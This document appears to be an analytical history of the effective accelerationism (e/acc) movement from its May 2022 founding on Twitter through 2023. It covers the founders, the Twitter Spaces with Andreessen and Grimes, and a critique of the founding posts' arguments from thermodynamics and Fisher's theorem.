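# The origins of effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022 and its spread to the end of 2023

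## The accounts that started e/acc and the name they chose

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement for faster technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence. Four pseudonymous Twitter accounts started it at the end of May 2022. Its supporters hold that markets and technology together have produced most of the improvement in human life, and that people who want to slow them down, out of fear of AI or a desire for control, do more harm than the dangers they warn about. The name combines two older ones, effective altruism and accelerationism, and readers need to know both to understand most of the joke and a fair part of the argument.

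### Effective altruism in mid-2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It formed around a group of Oxford philosophers in about 2010. Early adherents compared charities by how much they achieved with a given sum of money, and some took highly paid jobs so they could give much of their pay away. Others in the movement argued that human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so even a small reduction in its probability might do more good than any amount of ordinary charity. That reasoning led EA donors to fund much of the early research on risks from advanced AI.

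By 2022 effective altruism (EA) had a famous billionaire supporter, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the wider public first learned of EA through his rise and fall, though people in the technology industry had known its ideas for longer. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, compares the industry's support for AI safety research in those years to a financier's support for the arts, more goodwill than serious engagement. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, a joke at EA's expense was therefore meant for insiders.

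### Accelerationism and its factions

Accelerationism is a family of theories holding that capitalism and technology should be sped up rather than restrained. Noys coined the word as a critic of these theories. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), written more than ten years later, he recalls coining it and remains critical. The ideas are older than the word. In the 1970s, French philosophers asked whether intensifying capitalism might be the way out of it. In the 1990s, Nick Land, a British philosopher at the University of Warwick, developed this idea with his colleagues in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) and took it in a much stranger direction. Land sees capitalism as a feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other, eventually producing machine intelligence that doesn't need people. In his 2017 essay *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*,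 he refuses to separate the destruction of capitalism from its intensification. On this view, capital constantly destroys its own arrangements, and does so more thoroughly than any revolution from outside could.

That left room for opposing politics. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-accelerationism that would turn capitalism's technology against capitalism. Its pro-capitalist rival became known as right-accelerationism. A third camp, which called itself unconditional, thought the process would continue whatever anyone's politics demanded, and named the resulting attitude "anti-praxis". Cosmonaut's *The Future is the Past*, a hostile account, treats anti-praxis as a complete denial of human agency and the most faithful continuation of Land's CCRU work. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, written from inside the camp, more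 mildly describes it as practice that has shed its institutions.

Twitter users in the 2010s shortened the names of these camps to l/acc, r/acc and u/acc, with the letter before the slash identifying the kind of accelerationism. Anyone familiar with that part of the site could understand a new tag on the same pattern, or invent one.

The founders of e/acc took up the word even though it had also acquired a bad reputation. Noys describes far-right attackers who use it for violence meant to hasten social conflict, and Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) concedes at the start that most people who have heard the term have a low opinion of it.

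### Four accounts and a few days

The best known of the four is Beff Jezos, a pun on Jeff Bezos, which posted first as @BasedBeff and later as @BasedBeffJezos. In December 2023, Forbes identified the person behind it as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Later that month, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said that an anonymous account let him try out ideas, and that guarding his speech had been narrowing his thoughts. Bayeslord, whose name refers to Bayesian statistics, regularly talked with him and remained pseudonymous. The third account, @zestular, used the display name "swarthy" and wrote a Substack newsletter under that name. The fourth, @creatine_cycle, made the announcement but rarely appears in later writing about the movement.

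Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, includes screenshots from the first days. In one of them, @creatine_cycle tweeted "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged the other three. Within about two minutes, @zestular replied "e/acc. effective accelerationism" in a tweet timestamped 12:12 a.m. on 31 May 2022. The entry lists this exchange as the earliest known use of the name.

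Swarthy's Substack post defining the term is also dated 31 May. It probably came some hours later, because it embeds a tweet in which Beff Jezos refers to "our conversation" and its "post-humanist angles". That tweet had one retweet and three likes. In the embedded tweets, both Beff Jezos and Bayeslord already have "e/acc" after their names, so the practice of adding the tag to names seems to have begun at about the same time as the tag itself.

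Beff Jezos's own tweet, "Introducing effective accelerationism", is harder to date. Asparouhova says only that it appeared in May 2022. If the midnight reply was the name's first public appearance, the tweet must date from 31 May, allowing for time zone differences. In it he called e/acc a product of the tech Twitter "schizosphere" and invited readers to join a new endeavour. He later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. Early on 1 June he posted something closer to a statement of purpose. He wrote that effective accelerationism was what happened when machine learning engineers had had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" making themselves the gatekeepers of AI.

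Asparouhova describes the response as a mix of approval, criticism and bafflement, with several users asking what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja said accelerationism was "now just a buzzword". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the group "absolutely bonkers" and complained of fanaticism and a god complex. These two remarks are often cited as early reactions to the movement, but Asparouhova's essay gives no date for either, and they could easily be from 2023, when far more people had heard of e/acc. The dated reactions are more minor and less serious. On 19 June 2022 a user posted a design for an e/acc flag, red for "unstoppable progress", with small stars for technology, market, alignment and "poasting" and a big one for the singularity. The post got about two hundred likes.

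### What "effective" meant

In March 2023, nine months after the announcement, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord told the story in a live audio room on Twitter with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to a listener's rough typed notes, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Beff Jezos recalled that EA was popular "and we decided to troll them a bit". He thought "Zesty" had come up with the name but was unsure. The midnight screenshot supports his recollection, since it shows @zestular supplying the words. Zesty could not confirm it because, according to Bayeslord, they were taking a break from Twitter.

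In the same conversation, Beff Jezos gave the word "effective" its own meaning. He told talented engineers stuck in large companies that they should quit and build something of lasting use, and so be effective in contributing to the "techno-capital machine", the founders' phrase for markets and technology seen as one self-improving system that directs resources to whatever is useful. Another speaker, Amjad, gave a different explanation a little later. He said older accelerationists had expected capitalism's contradictions to break it, whereas e/acc saw a system that "keeps giving", and that this was the effective part.

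Two explanations in one evening suggest that the joke came first and the meanings followed. But in a post of 31 May, swarthy had already defined e/acc as ideas and practices that "seek to maximize the probability" of a technocapital singularity, the point at which technology and markets pass beyond human control, so that consciousness could flourish afterwards. Effective altruists also reason about AI by choosing a very large future good and maximising its probability, though the two groups differ over which future to aim at and what endangers it. Émile Torres emphasises this likeness in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, from December 2023. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put e/acc and effective altruism about an inch apart, and both some three feet from the researchers who study the harms AI does now. That is a fair description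 of how the two groups reason, but it seems too close for their politics, because they wanted opposite things from governments and laboratories. Swarthy evidently foresaw some confusion, and denied in the post that e/acc was the same thing as effective altruism or right-accelerationism.

### What the slash kept from Land

The "/acc" in the name placed e/acc in the older series, and early e/acc writing did draw on earlier accelerationism. Swarthy's post listed among its principles that technology and market forces are accelerating and can't be stopped, and it repeated lines from Land's 2017 essay, including its description of accelerationism as the self-awareness of capitalism. Six weeks later, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), Beff Jezos and Bayeslord described capitalism as a form of intelligence and acknowledged in a footnote that Land had stressed the same idea. Verdon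 was still using CCRU vocabulary at the end of 2023, when he called pessimism "hyperstitious". A hyperstition is a belief that helps make itself true, and Verdon planned to spread an optimistic one.

e/acc differed from Land's accelerationism mostly in mood. In the audio room, Andreessen summarised Land's position as one in which the machine has its own goals and mankind has become its slave. He and the founders had much the same machine in mind but expected it to bring abundance. Andreessen said that most accelerationists, left or right, wanted to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted growth. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Beff Jezos answered, "Nailed it." The founders also departed sharply from anti-praxis by giving people something to do. "HUMANS HAVE AGENCY RIGHT NOW", swarthy wrote.

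They kept some of Land's indifference to the human species. The July notes express no particular loyalty to biological life, and in them Beff Jezos calls himself a post-humanist because he thinks intelligence will have to leave the body behind to reach the stars. A reader who learned of e/acc through Andreessen's talk of economic growth could miss this.

Accelerationists of the older kind were scornful of e/acc. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism*, a blog post from late 2023, calls it "rubbish" and a rebranding of market optimism for the age of AI. Xenogothic complains that e/acc has thrown out the revolutionary sentiment central to accelerationism, the wish to use capitalism's own energies to get beyond it. The post doesn't deny that e/acc is a form of accelerationism, though the complaint is sometimes read that way. Xenogothic says that many in the old scene recognised e/acc at once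 as "a centrist accelerationism", and enjoyed seeing the start-up investor Garry Tan confirm this by describing himself as a moderate Democrat for whom e/acc meant technological optimism. The lack of revolutionary sentiment separates e/acc from the left of the tradition much more than from Land, who, as Xenogothic concedes, never hated capitalism.

Noys, who has no wish to protect the accelerationist label, counts e/acc as accelerationism. He presents it as accelerationism returning in the upper levels of the corporate world, and as a sign of how persistent the right-wing strand has been. The textual evidence favors his view. The borrowings from Land are explicit, and the economics are nearly the same as right-accelerationism's, so swarthy's disclaimer about right-accelerationism rests on e/acc's hopeful mood and concern for consciousness.

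### The grievance behind the joke

Trolling explains the form of the name but not why these people wanted to troll EA in particular. Bayeslord gave a reason in the March 2023 conversation, starting with "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose work on existential risk had done much to turn EA towards AI. Bayeslord, who admitted to "super paraphrasing", read the paper as recommending a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government.

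Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. His hypothesis is that the urn also holds a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. "By default" means in a world like the present one, with limited policing, weak global governance and many people with varied motives, a few of them murderous. If the hypothesis is true, a general ability to survive such discoveries would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom sketches an extreme version in which everyone wears a monitoring device, and he also discusses how such powers could go wrong, including by enabling tyranny. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be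 confident that it is false.

Bayeslord described the parts of Bostrom's argument correctly but left out that it was conditional. The omission is serious because the paper is largely an attempt to work out what would follow from a premise that Bostrom leaves open. Still, a reader who finds the premise likely will reach the case for surveillance by following Bostrom's reasoning, and it was reasonable to ask what would happen if rich and well-connected people found it likely.

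Bayeslord worried that such people now existed. Conversations with Beff Jezos about this went back to "last January", which must mean January 2022, because Bayeslord remembered Bankman-Fried as then gaining power and starting to push politics in a certain direction. To Bayeslord, money, political influence and a theory that could justify total control seemed to be coming together, and a clampdown on technology looked likely to follow. This part of the case is weak, because Bayeslord spoke of "likely implicit agreement" among the powerful and named nobody who had proposed anything like Bostrom's monitoring scheme. The recollection also dates from after the collapse of FTX, when Bankman-Fried had become easy to blame.

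The writings of 2022 support half of the story. In a tweet on 1 June, Beff Jezos attacked would-be gatekeepers of AI. The July notes argue that top-down control of society would fail even with a "CCP-style panopticon" to watch everyone, then attack what they call the "anti-AGI factions" of EA (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities). The fear of surveillance and central control was therefore there from the start, but neither text mentions Bankman-Fried.

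### Who founded it

Sources disagree about whom to credit, partly because they refer to different documents. One version credits all four accounts with the May 2022 newsletter post. Know Your Meme credits that post to swarthy alone and the July notes to Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. The second version is almost certainly right, because the May post appeared in swarthy's own newsletter and the July notes, written by people with every reason to know, refer to "the original post by Swarthy". The four-author version probably confuses a tweet that named four accounts with a post that one of them wrote.

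Later accounts credited fewer people with starting e/acc. In March 2023 Beff Jezos still mentioned "a few other guys" in the early conversations and said Zesty had probably come up with the name. In December Verdon told Fridman that he had written "the manifesto" with his co-founder, Bayeslord. That is accurate if he meant the July notes, but it leaves out the earlier post credited in those notes. In his introduction, Fridman credits Beff Jezos alone with creating the movement, and the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu calls Verdon "the founder" in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Studio Dirt notes that e/acc describes itself as leaderless, but dates the canonical Substack texts only to July 2022, when Beff Jezos began publishing them.

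The surviving evidence from the first night suggests that e/acc began with a group of four, in which @creatine_cycle announced the idea and @zestular named it and then wrote it up. Credit later shifted towards Verdon, largely because he stayed, posted constantly and could eventually be identified by journalists by his face and legal name.

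## How the Twitter Spaces turned conversation into a movement

The founders got to know each other in Twitter Spaces, live group audio rooms that anyone could join and that hosts often didn't record. They say e/acc took shape in these rooms in 2021 and 2022. Almost everything known about those conversations comes from memory, and the founders described them between March 2023 and 2026, when they already knew the idea had caught on.

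### Rooms at three in the morning

Verdon was working at Google X, the company's research division, when he began holding these late-night talks. AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024) contains a machine transcript of a February 2024 Space in which he told the story. He said the division's secrecy had kept him from socialising much even with colleagues, so he looked for like-minded people online. He compared the 3 a.m. conversations to talking around a campfire after a hunt.

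Bayeslord gave the fullest description of the Spaces on 3 March 2023, in the one with Andreessen. According to the rough notes on diyhpl.us, five or ten people, perhaps sometimes twenty, would be there at three or four in the morning. Bayeslord and Beff Jezos improvised easily together, and over a month or two they began to set out beliefs they thought many people already held but had no word for. They gave these beliefs a joke label, which spread. Nine days later, Bayeslord gave the musician Grimes a shorter version in another Space, according to similar notes in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023). He said that someone took notes on what they were saying "at 2am to 5 people", that they put the notes on Substack, and that the response shocked them.

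Accounts differ on when the late-night talks began. Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, places them in the early days of the Covid pandemic, which would mean 2020. Verdon thought in 2024 that they had begun in 2021, while Bayeslord's "a year ago", said in March 2023, implies early 2022. Verdon and Bayeslord can both be right if the rooms began in 2021 as company for an isolated engineer and the month or two of working out a doctrine came the next spring, just before the movement got its name. Asparouhova's date looks too early. There is also evidence from July 2022, when Beff Jezos and Bayeslord opened *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* by calling it quickly assembled notes that followed "several of our public and private conversations". The conversations therefore came before the text, though some evidently took place outside the Spaces.

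Live audio suited people who were still working out what they thought. A speaker could try an unfinished idea on a dozen strangers, hear someone extend it, and drop it without leaving a written version to quote. Beff Jezos told Grimes that a tweet could never do justice to a subtle debate but that longer audio might.

### What the pseudonyms did

Beff Jezos told Grimes that the people in the early rooms were machine learning engineers at large technology companies, who used pseudonyms so they could say what they believed without a PR department censoring their tweets. Verdon chose the joke name "Beff Jezos" partly as cover. In a 2026 interview on Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he said he had hoped the name would make people think of Amazon rather than Google.

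He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 that the account had freed his thinking, and that he wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job, record or status. He compared building a following from nothing to restarting a video game when you already know how to beat it.

In the 2026 interview, however, Verdon called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character". He had noticed that Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, which drove opinion on any question to two extremes. He would therefore take the position opposite the prevailing opinion, wherever his own views fell between safety and unfettered acceleration. This may have been a good way to shift a debate, but it was a poor way to test his ideas, because the audience was judging an exaggeration of them.

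Verdon agreed with Fridman that the journalists who identified him as Beff Jezos had relied mainly on comparing his voice in recorded talks with Jezos's voice in Spaces.

### Short posts and few targets

The Spaces produced short statements. Bayeslord said the group were busy and didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals in the style of LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI had been publishing long essays for years. They would just state their principles, and people who recognised those principles would acknowledge each other across Twitter. This brevity left critics little to attack while the idea was young, an advantage that Bayeslord said was unintentional and that the group noticed only later.

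The jokes were more deliberate. Beff Jezos told Grimes that a post needed "high memetic fitness", meaning that people had to want to pass it on, to survive on a platform where an algorithm decides what anyone sees. In 2026 he said that a long, careful post took a long time and few people read it, whereas he could send a hundred tweets in a day and get far more views.

### Accident or design

In Bayeslord's account, e/acc was a lucky experiment, but Beff Jezos said in the same Space that it was designed as "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", according to diyhpl.us. He said it was meant to counter a pessimism about AI that had left talented friends depressed and, he had heard, had driven some people to suicide. He called the method "inverse design", which meant choosing the behaviour he wanted, in this case people building technology faster and supporting each other, and then working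 back to a culture that would produce it.

Some of this conflict is only apparent, because people can try to write something catchy and still be astonished when it catches on. Bayeslord also admitted to Grimes that some of it was deliberate, but distinguished between putting a message you believe into the form most likely to spread and choosing a message because it will spread. Bayeslord said they had only done the first. Beff Jezos could also have sincerely wanted to cheer up his friends without foreseeing a movement.

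Beff Jezos's claim that they engineered a culture in advance looks like hindsight. Nine days after making it, he told Grimes that e/acc was "originally just us writing down some thoughts", that a community had eventually formed, and that it ran mostly on vibes. The posts from 2022 fit this later account better. They include a midnight joke about inventing a philosophy and an announcement he later called a shitpost, and none reads like the first stage of a plan.

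Verdon's later accounts put more emphasis on strategy. In December 2023 he told Fridman of a responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism". Two months later, in the Space that AlphaGrowth transcribed, he said the founders had set out to engineer something like a virus. By 2026 he was describing a war for space in people's minds, which he thought worth fighting because policy follows opinion, and he said his side had won it for now. The founders probably developed the strategy gradually, as they saw which posts spread and wrote more like them. By March 2023 "memetic warfare" fairly described what they were doing, and it would have been easy to assume later that they had planned it from the start.

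### The Space with Marc Andreessen

The Twitter Spaces had grown by 3 March 2023, when the speakers included Andreessen and Amjad Masad, who runs the programming platform Replit. Andreessen called himself an unironic accelerationist, though he wasn't sure he was a full effective one. He also gave his reasons for the growth-centred definition of e/acc that Beff Jezos accepted at once. He said the main problem since the 1970s had been too little change. Without growth, he argued, politics had become a fight over fixed shares, and the remedy was to go as fast as possible.

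Masad called Andreessen's definition "pretty solid". It left out thermodynamics, post-humanism and even AI, all of which mattered greatly to the founders, but nobody asked him to add them. Such a loose doctrine was easy for a famous investor to join. Masad had come to it in much the same way. He said in the Grimes Space that people kept telling him his posts were e/acc, and that when he read the founders' writing, it explained the world in ways he already understood. He also said e/acc was "actually not about AI at all", although the conversation was almost entirely about AI.

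The speakers were much less accommodating toward "decels", their word for people who want AI slowed down, and discussed them mostly as a psychological type. Beff Jezos said that decels weren't builders and wanted growth to slow so that they could decide how to divide a limited pie. Masad thought they lacked discipline in their own lives and so longed for a father figure at the head of a world government. Andreessen saw the communist impulse in them and warned about scribblers and the governments that back them, using Lenin as his example. In his telling, Lenin spent decades as a fringe exile writing articles nobody read, until the German government sent him home by train with money.

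Only Beff Jezos offered something closer to an argument. He took the statistician Ronald Fisher's idea that a population adapts faster when its members differ more, and applied it to companies, cultures and AI models. A system with less variation is also easier to control. He concluded that slowing things down and seeking control were the same goal. The analogy is reasonable enough, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Someone may want to slow AI because they think it could kill people, and still dislike central control as much as he does. None of the speakers held that view, so nobody objected.

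Well into the evening, someone asked what the decels were proposing. Bayeslord began with Bankman-Fried's disgrace and named policies only when Masad asked about regulating GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Bayeslord said people had suggested that, along with licences for training models or for holding large amounts of data or computing power. Bayeslord saw this as a massive risk to acceleration, because chips are so hard to make that they were the most fragile point in the system. Beff Jezos worried about China's hold on metals, a possible invasion of Taiwan, and a future in which Nvidia sold GPUs only to approved organisations. He wanted a completely different kind of AI hardware that didn't rely on existing supply chains.

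E/acc had a definite position on this subject, and one of its founders had a financial interest in it. Verdon later told Fridman that around the time he wrote the 2022 notes, he founded Extropic, which is developing a new kind of computing hardware for AI, and that he kept his link to the company private. As Beff Jezos, he said in the Space that he wanted to work on new hardware, but probably few listeners knew he already had a company for that purpose, and his pseudonym made it hard to find out.

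Andreessen then asked what might turn the quarrel physically violent. He had been a prominent figure in technology when Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was mailing bombs, and said he had not opened physical mail since. He argued that anyone who literally believed the world was ending would do anything. Beff Jezos answered that e/acc supporters and effective altruists went to the same parties and got on well. Near the end, Bayeslord mentioned that some people had accused e/acc of violent inclinations, and unconditionally disavowed all physical violence in its name. Bayeslord argued that nobody needs to force acceleration because it is already under way and built into how the universe operates. That reason is weaker than the disavowal, because Bayeslord had just described chip regulation as a massive risk. If regulators could seriously hinder acceleration, its supporters can't assume it will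 continue without their help.

### Grimes's warning

Grimes came to the Space of 12 March 2023 as a friendly critic. She too was against the "doomers", the movement's word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and she thought that in conversation she and the founders mostly agreed. But she worried about how they tweeted. She said that posts about the futility of trying to stop the train were making people at non-profits panic and agitate for regulation, which e/acc wanted to prevent. According to diyhpl.us, she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to go for top-down rules, and she blamed things the founders had been saying. She had also met people at parties who apologised at length before suggesting that researchers should understand what happens inside AI models. She argued that attacking doomers led newcomers to look them up, and that there was far more to read about doom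 than about optimism. She advised the founders to assume that the whole world was listening, and to open new anonymous accounts if they wanted to keep shitposting.

Beff Jezos was unwilling to soften his tone. He said he and his friends were "just some anons on twitter", while the other side controlled the minds of executives at companies worth billions. He had already asked whether accelerationism had even come up among regulators. Grimes thought it soon would. She recalled Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez bringing it up the year before, but said that nothing had come of it and that she didn't think Ocasio-Cortez was addressing the founders. Her evidence of harm was thin: one unnamed lobbyist and some frightened acquaintances. Later that month, over a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. The founders' tweets can have added only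 a little to the concern about AI, since by Asparouhova's account people in AI safety had worried about such systems for many years and ChatGPT brought the subject to everyone else.

Grimes had a stronger point about the confusion. Bayeslord conceded that the founders' terms mattered more as the audience grew, and asked whether they were criticising alignment, safety, reliability engineering or "dooming". Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, caused the most confusion. When Bayeslord agreed that considering risks was important, Grimes said the founders' tweets didn't make this clear. Bayeslord answered that there was nothing wrong with alignment work and they had said so many times, including on the podcast Moment of Zen, which had released their interview the day before. Beff Jezos added that the founders were probably more in favour of alignment than many doomers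 were.

The founders had a consistent position. They supported technical work on making AI reliable, and they opposed GPU licences and people who used the language of safety to gain power. But they took hours of audio to explain this, and far more people saw the tweets. The Moment of Zen interview also had a chapter called "Why AI safety is the wrong frame". Asparouhova, who is sympathetic to e/acc, grants that it is tempting to dismiss because it seems unclear about what it advocates. She quotes Bayeslord saying that there should not be "a single tweet" more about e/acc opposing alignment work, and that e/acc also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

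## The founding Substack posts and their argument from physics

The founders had already made their case in 2022, in two short Substack posts with rather different moods. Swarthy's post of 31 May, the more anxious of the two, is a list of ten numbered points, as transcribed by Know Your Meme. The first is that humanity's overarching goal is to preserve "the light of consciousness", a phrase swarthy took from a 2018 tweet by Elon Musk. In the sixth, swarthy concedes that better technology makes it easier to wipe out every conscious being in this part of the cosmos, but adds that trying to stall progress has risks too. In the eighth, swarthy argues that whoever first controls the settings of AI and technocapital will have immense power over the future of consciousness.

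An effective altruist could accept all of that and conclude that AI developers should go slowly. Swarthy concluded otherwise because of the further claims that technology and markets are accelerating and that nothing can stop them. If so, people can only decide who directs them. So the separation from effective altruism that swarthy insisted on depends less on values than on a factual claim about whether anyone can slow AI down.

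In a 30 May tweet that swarthy embedded in the post, Bayeslord also admitted to being "a bit apprehensive about all of this" but said that the train wasn't slowing down and that "you cannot melt the GPUs". The July notes recommend recent posts by Bayeslord and swarthy as further reading, but contain very little of this apprehension.

The appeal to physics probably also dates from the first day. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes an e/acc "manifesto" that describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands", and says that it claims a basis in the second law of thermodynamics. She doesn't name the text, but another passage she quotes matches swarthy's tenth point word for word. In May the idea appeared without a supporting argument, which came six weeks later.

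### From matter to markets

Beff Jezos and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. They start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate that energy. They describe life as matter that has become good at capturing free energy, the energy available to do work, and turning it into entropy, roughly disorder. Life replicates, they argue, because a larger number of living things uses up free energy faster, which makes evolution a special case of a physical law.

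In this argument, intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. An animal that notices a pattern in its surroundings can use it to find food the same day, without waiting for its descendants to evolve. The founders posit that intelligence becomes conscious once it passes a certain scale.

The argument then extends from organisms to organisations. Firms, states and other groups are "meta-organisms", wholes made up of many agents, and under capitalism they compete for resources. The resources typically go to those most useful to civilisation, itself a still larger organism. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, because it keeps rearranging civilisation to capture whatever energy or usefulness it can find. Central control interferes with this process and is bound to fail, so people should help the process along, even if intelligence ends up leaving biological bodies behind.

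The argument begins with claims about molecules, which physicists can test. Its later claim that markets send resources to whatever is useful to civilisation comes from economics, and economists have long known exceptions to it. For example, a factory that pollutes a river can make its owners rich and everyone downstream poorer. Dissipative adaptation can't settle such a case, because the factory dissipates energy whether or not the river is clean.

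### What the theorems prove

The founders derive dissipative adaptation from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem has that name. Citation Needed treats the phrase as name-dropping, part of the "thin philosophical veneer" that it finds on both e/acc and effective altruism. The phrase runs together three real results, and the most relevant is the relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

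P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp((W − ΔF) / kT)

Suppose an experimenter pulls open a folded molecule in water, then runs the same pull in reverse, starting each time from equilibrium. W is the work done on the molecule in one pull, which varies because the water jostles it. P_F(W) is the probability that the forward pull takes work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the reverse gives the same amount back. ΔF is the free energy of the final equilibrium state minus that of the initial one, T is the temperature of the water, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. W − ΔF is the wasted work. If a pull wastes 5kT, the forward event is about 148 times as probable as its reverse.

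Under Christopher Jarzynski's 1997 equality, the mean of exp(−W/kT) over many forward pulls equals exp(−ΔF/kT). The older fluctuation-dissipation theorem links how a system responds to a small push with how it jiggles when left alone. The muddled name is a minor fault because both results are closely related to Crooks's relation. Jarzynski's equality follows from it in a few lines, and so does a form of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem when the disturbance is small.

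The founders' conclusion is a more serious problem. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. But the exponential in Crooks's relation compares the probability of a process with that of its reversal. It implies that wasteful processes are hard to undo, but doesn't rank one future against another. A forest fire, for example, dissipates a great deal of energy and is practically irreversible, yet it leaves less life than before.

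England's own papers give the founders' argument more support, but not enough. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013) derives a minimum for the entropy that a replicator must produce. If copies form at a rate g and fall apart at a rate δ, each replication must produce total entropy of at least k ln(g/δ), which is about 6.9k for a replicator that forms a thousand times as fast as it decays. Replication requires at least this much entropy production, but exceeding the minimum doesn't make anything replicate.

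In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), England compared different outcomes from the same starting point. The likelihood of each outcome depends on the work absorbed along the way, the energy of the final state, and how easily the system can get from one state to another. The history of absorbed work determines which outcome is likelier only when the other two factors are about equal. England presented dissipative adaptation as a general hypothesis to explore. Later research that he took part in, on swarms of simple robots, found that driven systems settled into arrangements where the drive disturbed them less. Neither paper derives intelligence, capitalism or a growing civilisation.

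Even a complete version of the theory would be little help in predicting speed, which is what accelerationists care about. Thermodynamics determines the direction of a change but not its rate. For example, graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to observe.

### Fisher's theorem and its limits

The founders turn to biology for their economics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* cited Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Beff Jezos later used in the Space with Andreessen, as a reason to keep a civilisation's variance, or diversity, high. In the theorem's simplest case, where offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, average fitness rises in one generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average.

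Suppose half a population leaves 1.0 offspring each and the other half 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so selection raises the mean by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. If the two groups leave 0.6 and 1.6 offspring instead, the mean is still 1.1, but the variance is 0.25 and the rise is about 0.227, twenty-five times as large. So far, the founders are right that selection raises the mean more when there is more variation.

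The gain comes from the weaker group shrinking from half the population to about 27 percent in one generation. After five generations the fitter group makes up over 99 percent, and the variance has fallen from 0.25 to less than 0.01. Selection uses up the variance that drives it, so something else has to supply more, such as mutation in nature or new firms in an economy. Fisher's theorem doesn't guarantee that competition will supply it. If competition reduces a market to one giant firm, very little variance is left.

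The theorem also describes only the change due to selection in a fixed environment. The founders want variance so that civilisation can adapt when conditions change, which the theorem doesn't cover. Their intuition is still sensible, since a varied population is more likely to contain something suited to a new situation, but that reasoning doesn't depend on Fisher's theorem.

Fitness doesn't measure welfare either, only the number of offspring, so a bacterium that resists every antibiotic may be very fit. The nearest equivalent for a firm is growth, which can come from a better medicine or a more addictive product. The argument also depends on the population surviving its own experiments. When a restaurant fails, it harms few people besides its owners, and the rest of the trade learns from it. If a failed AI experiment could kill everyone, as e/acc's opponents feared, nobody would be left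 to select the better variant.

### Why central control should fail

The founders' case against planners relies less on physics and is stronger as a result. They argue that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system, see only part of it, and receive information that degrades as it passes up the hierarchy. Even a state that watched everyone would have to reduce what it saw to models simple enough for people to understand. A hierarchy is also fragile, because corrupting the few people at the top corrupts everything below them. They add that planners suppress variety, and that a more adaptable society eventually overtakes theirs.

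Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about scattered knowledge in 1945, without thermodynamics, and it remains a strong reason to doubt that anyone could plan an economy in detail. Verdon developed the point about fragility on the Lex Fridman Podcast, drawing on his work in quantum computing, where engineers spread information across many parts so that damage to one part doesn't destroy the information. He allows for hierarchy, and his model is a company in which programmers adjust their code during the day, managers check in once a week, and executives check in less often and look further ahead.

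That picture has room for regulators, who could work at the slow, broad level and step in when something goes badly wrong. A government doesn't need a complete model of the economy to ban lead in petrol. The founders' argument is strong against a ministry that picks which AI systems society should have, but much weaker against a rule that developers must test for one specific danger. The founders could reply that narrow rules expand, and Verdon warned Fridman that people can always demand one more degree of safety. That political prediction may well be right, but it doesn't follow from chaos theory.

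The appeal to chaos also weakens the founders' case for optimism. Verdon declined to give Fridman a probability that AI will kill most people because, he said, the world is far too chaotic for such estimates. In the same interview he said the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". If small uncertainties grow too fast for anyone to forecast a catastrophe, they make it equally hard to forecast a better future. Physics might at most favour growth in general, and that growth could include a catastrophe for humans.

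### The will of the universe

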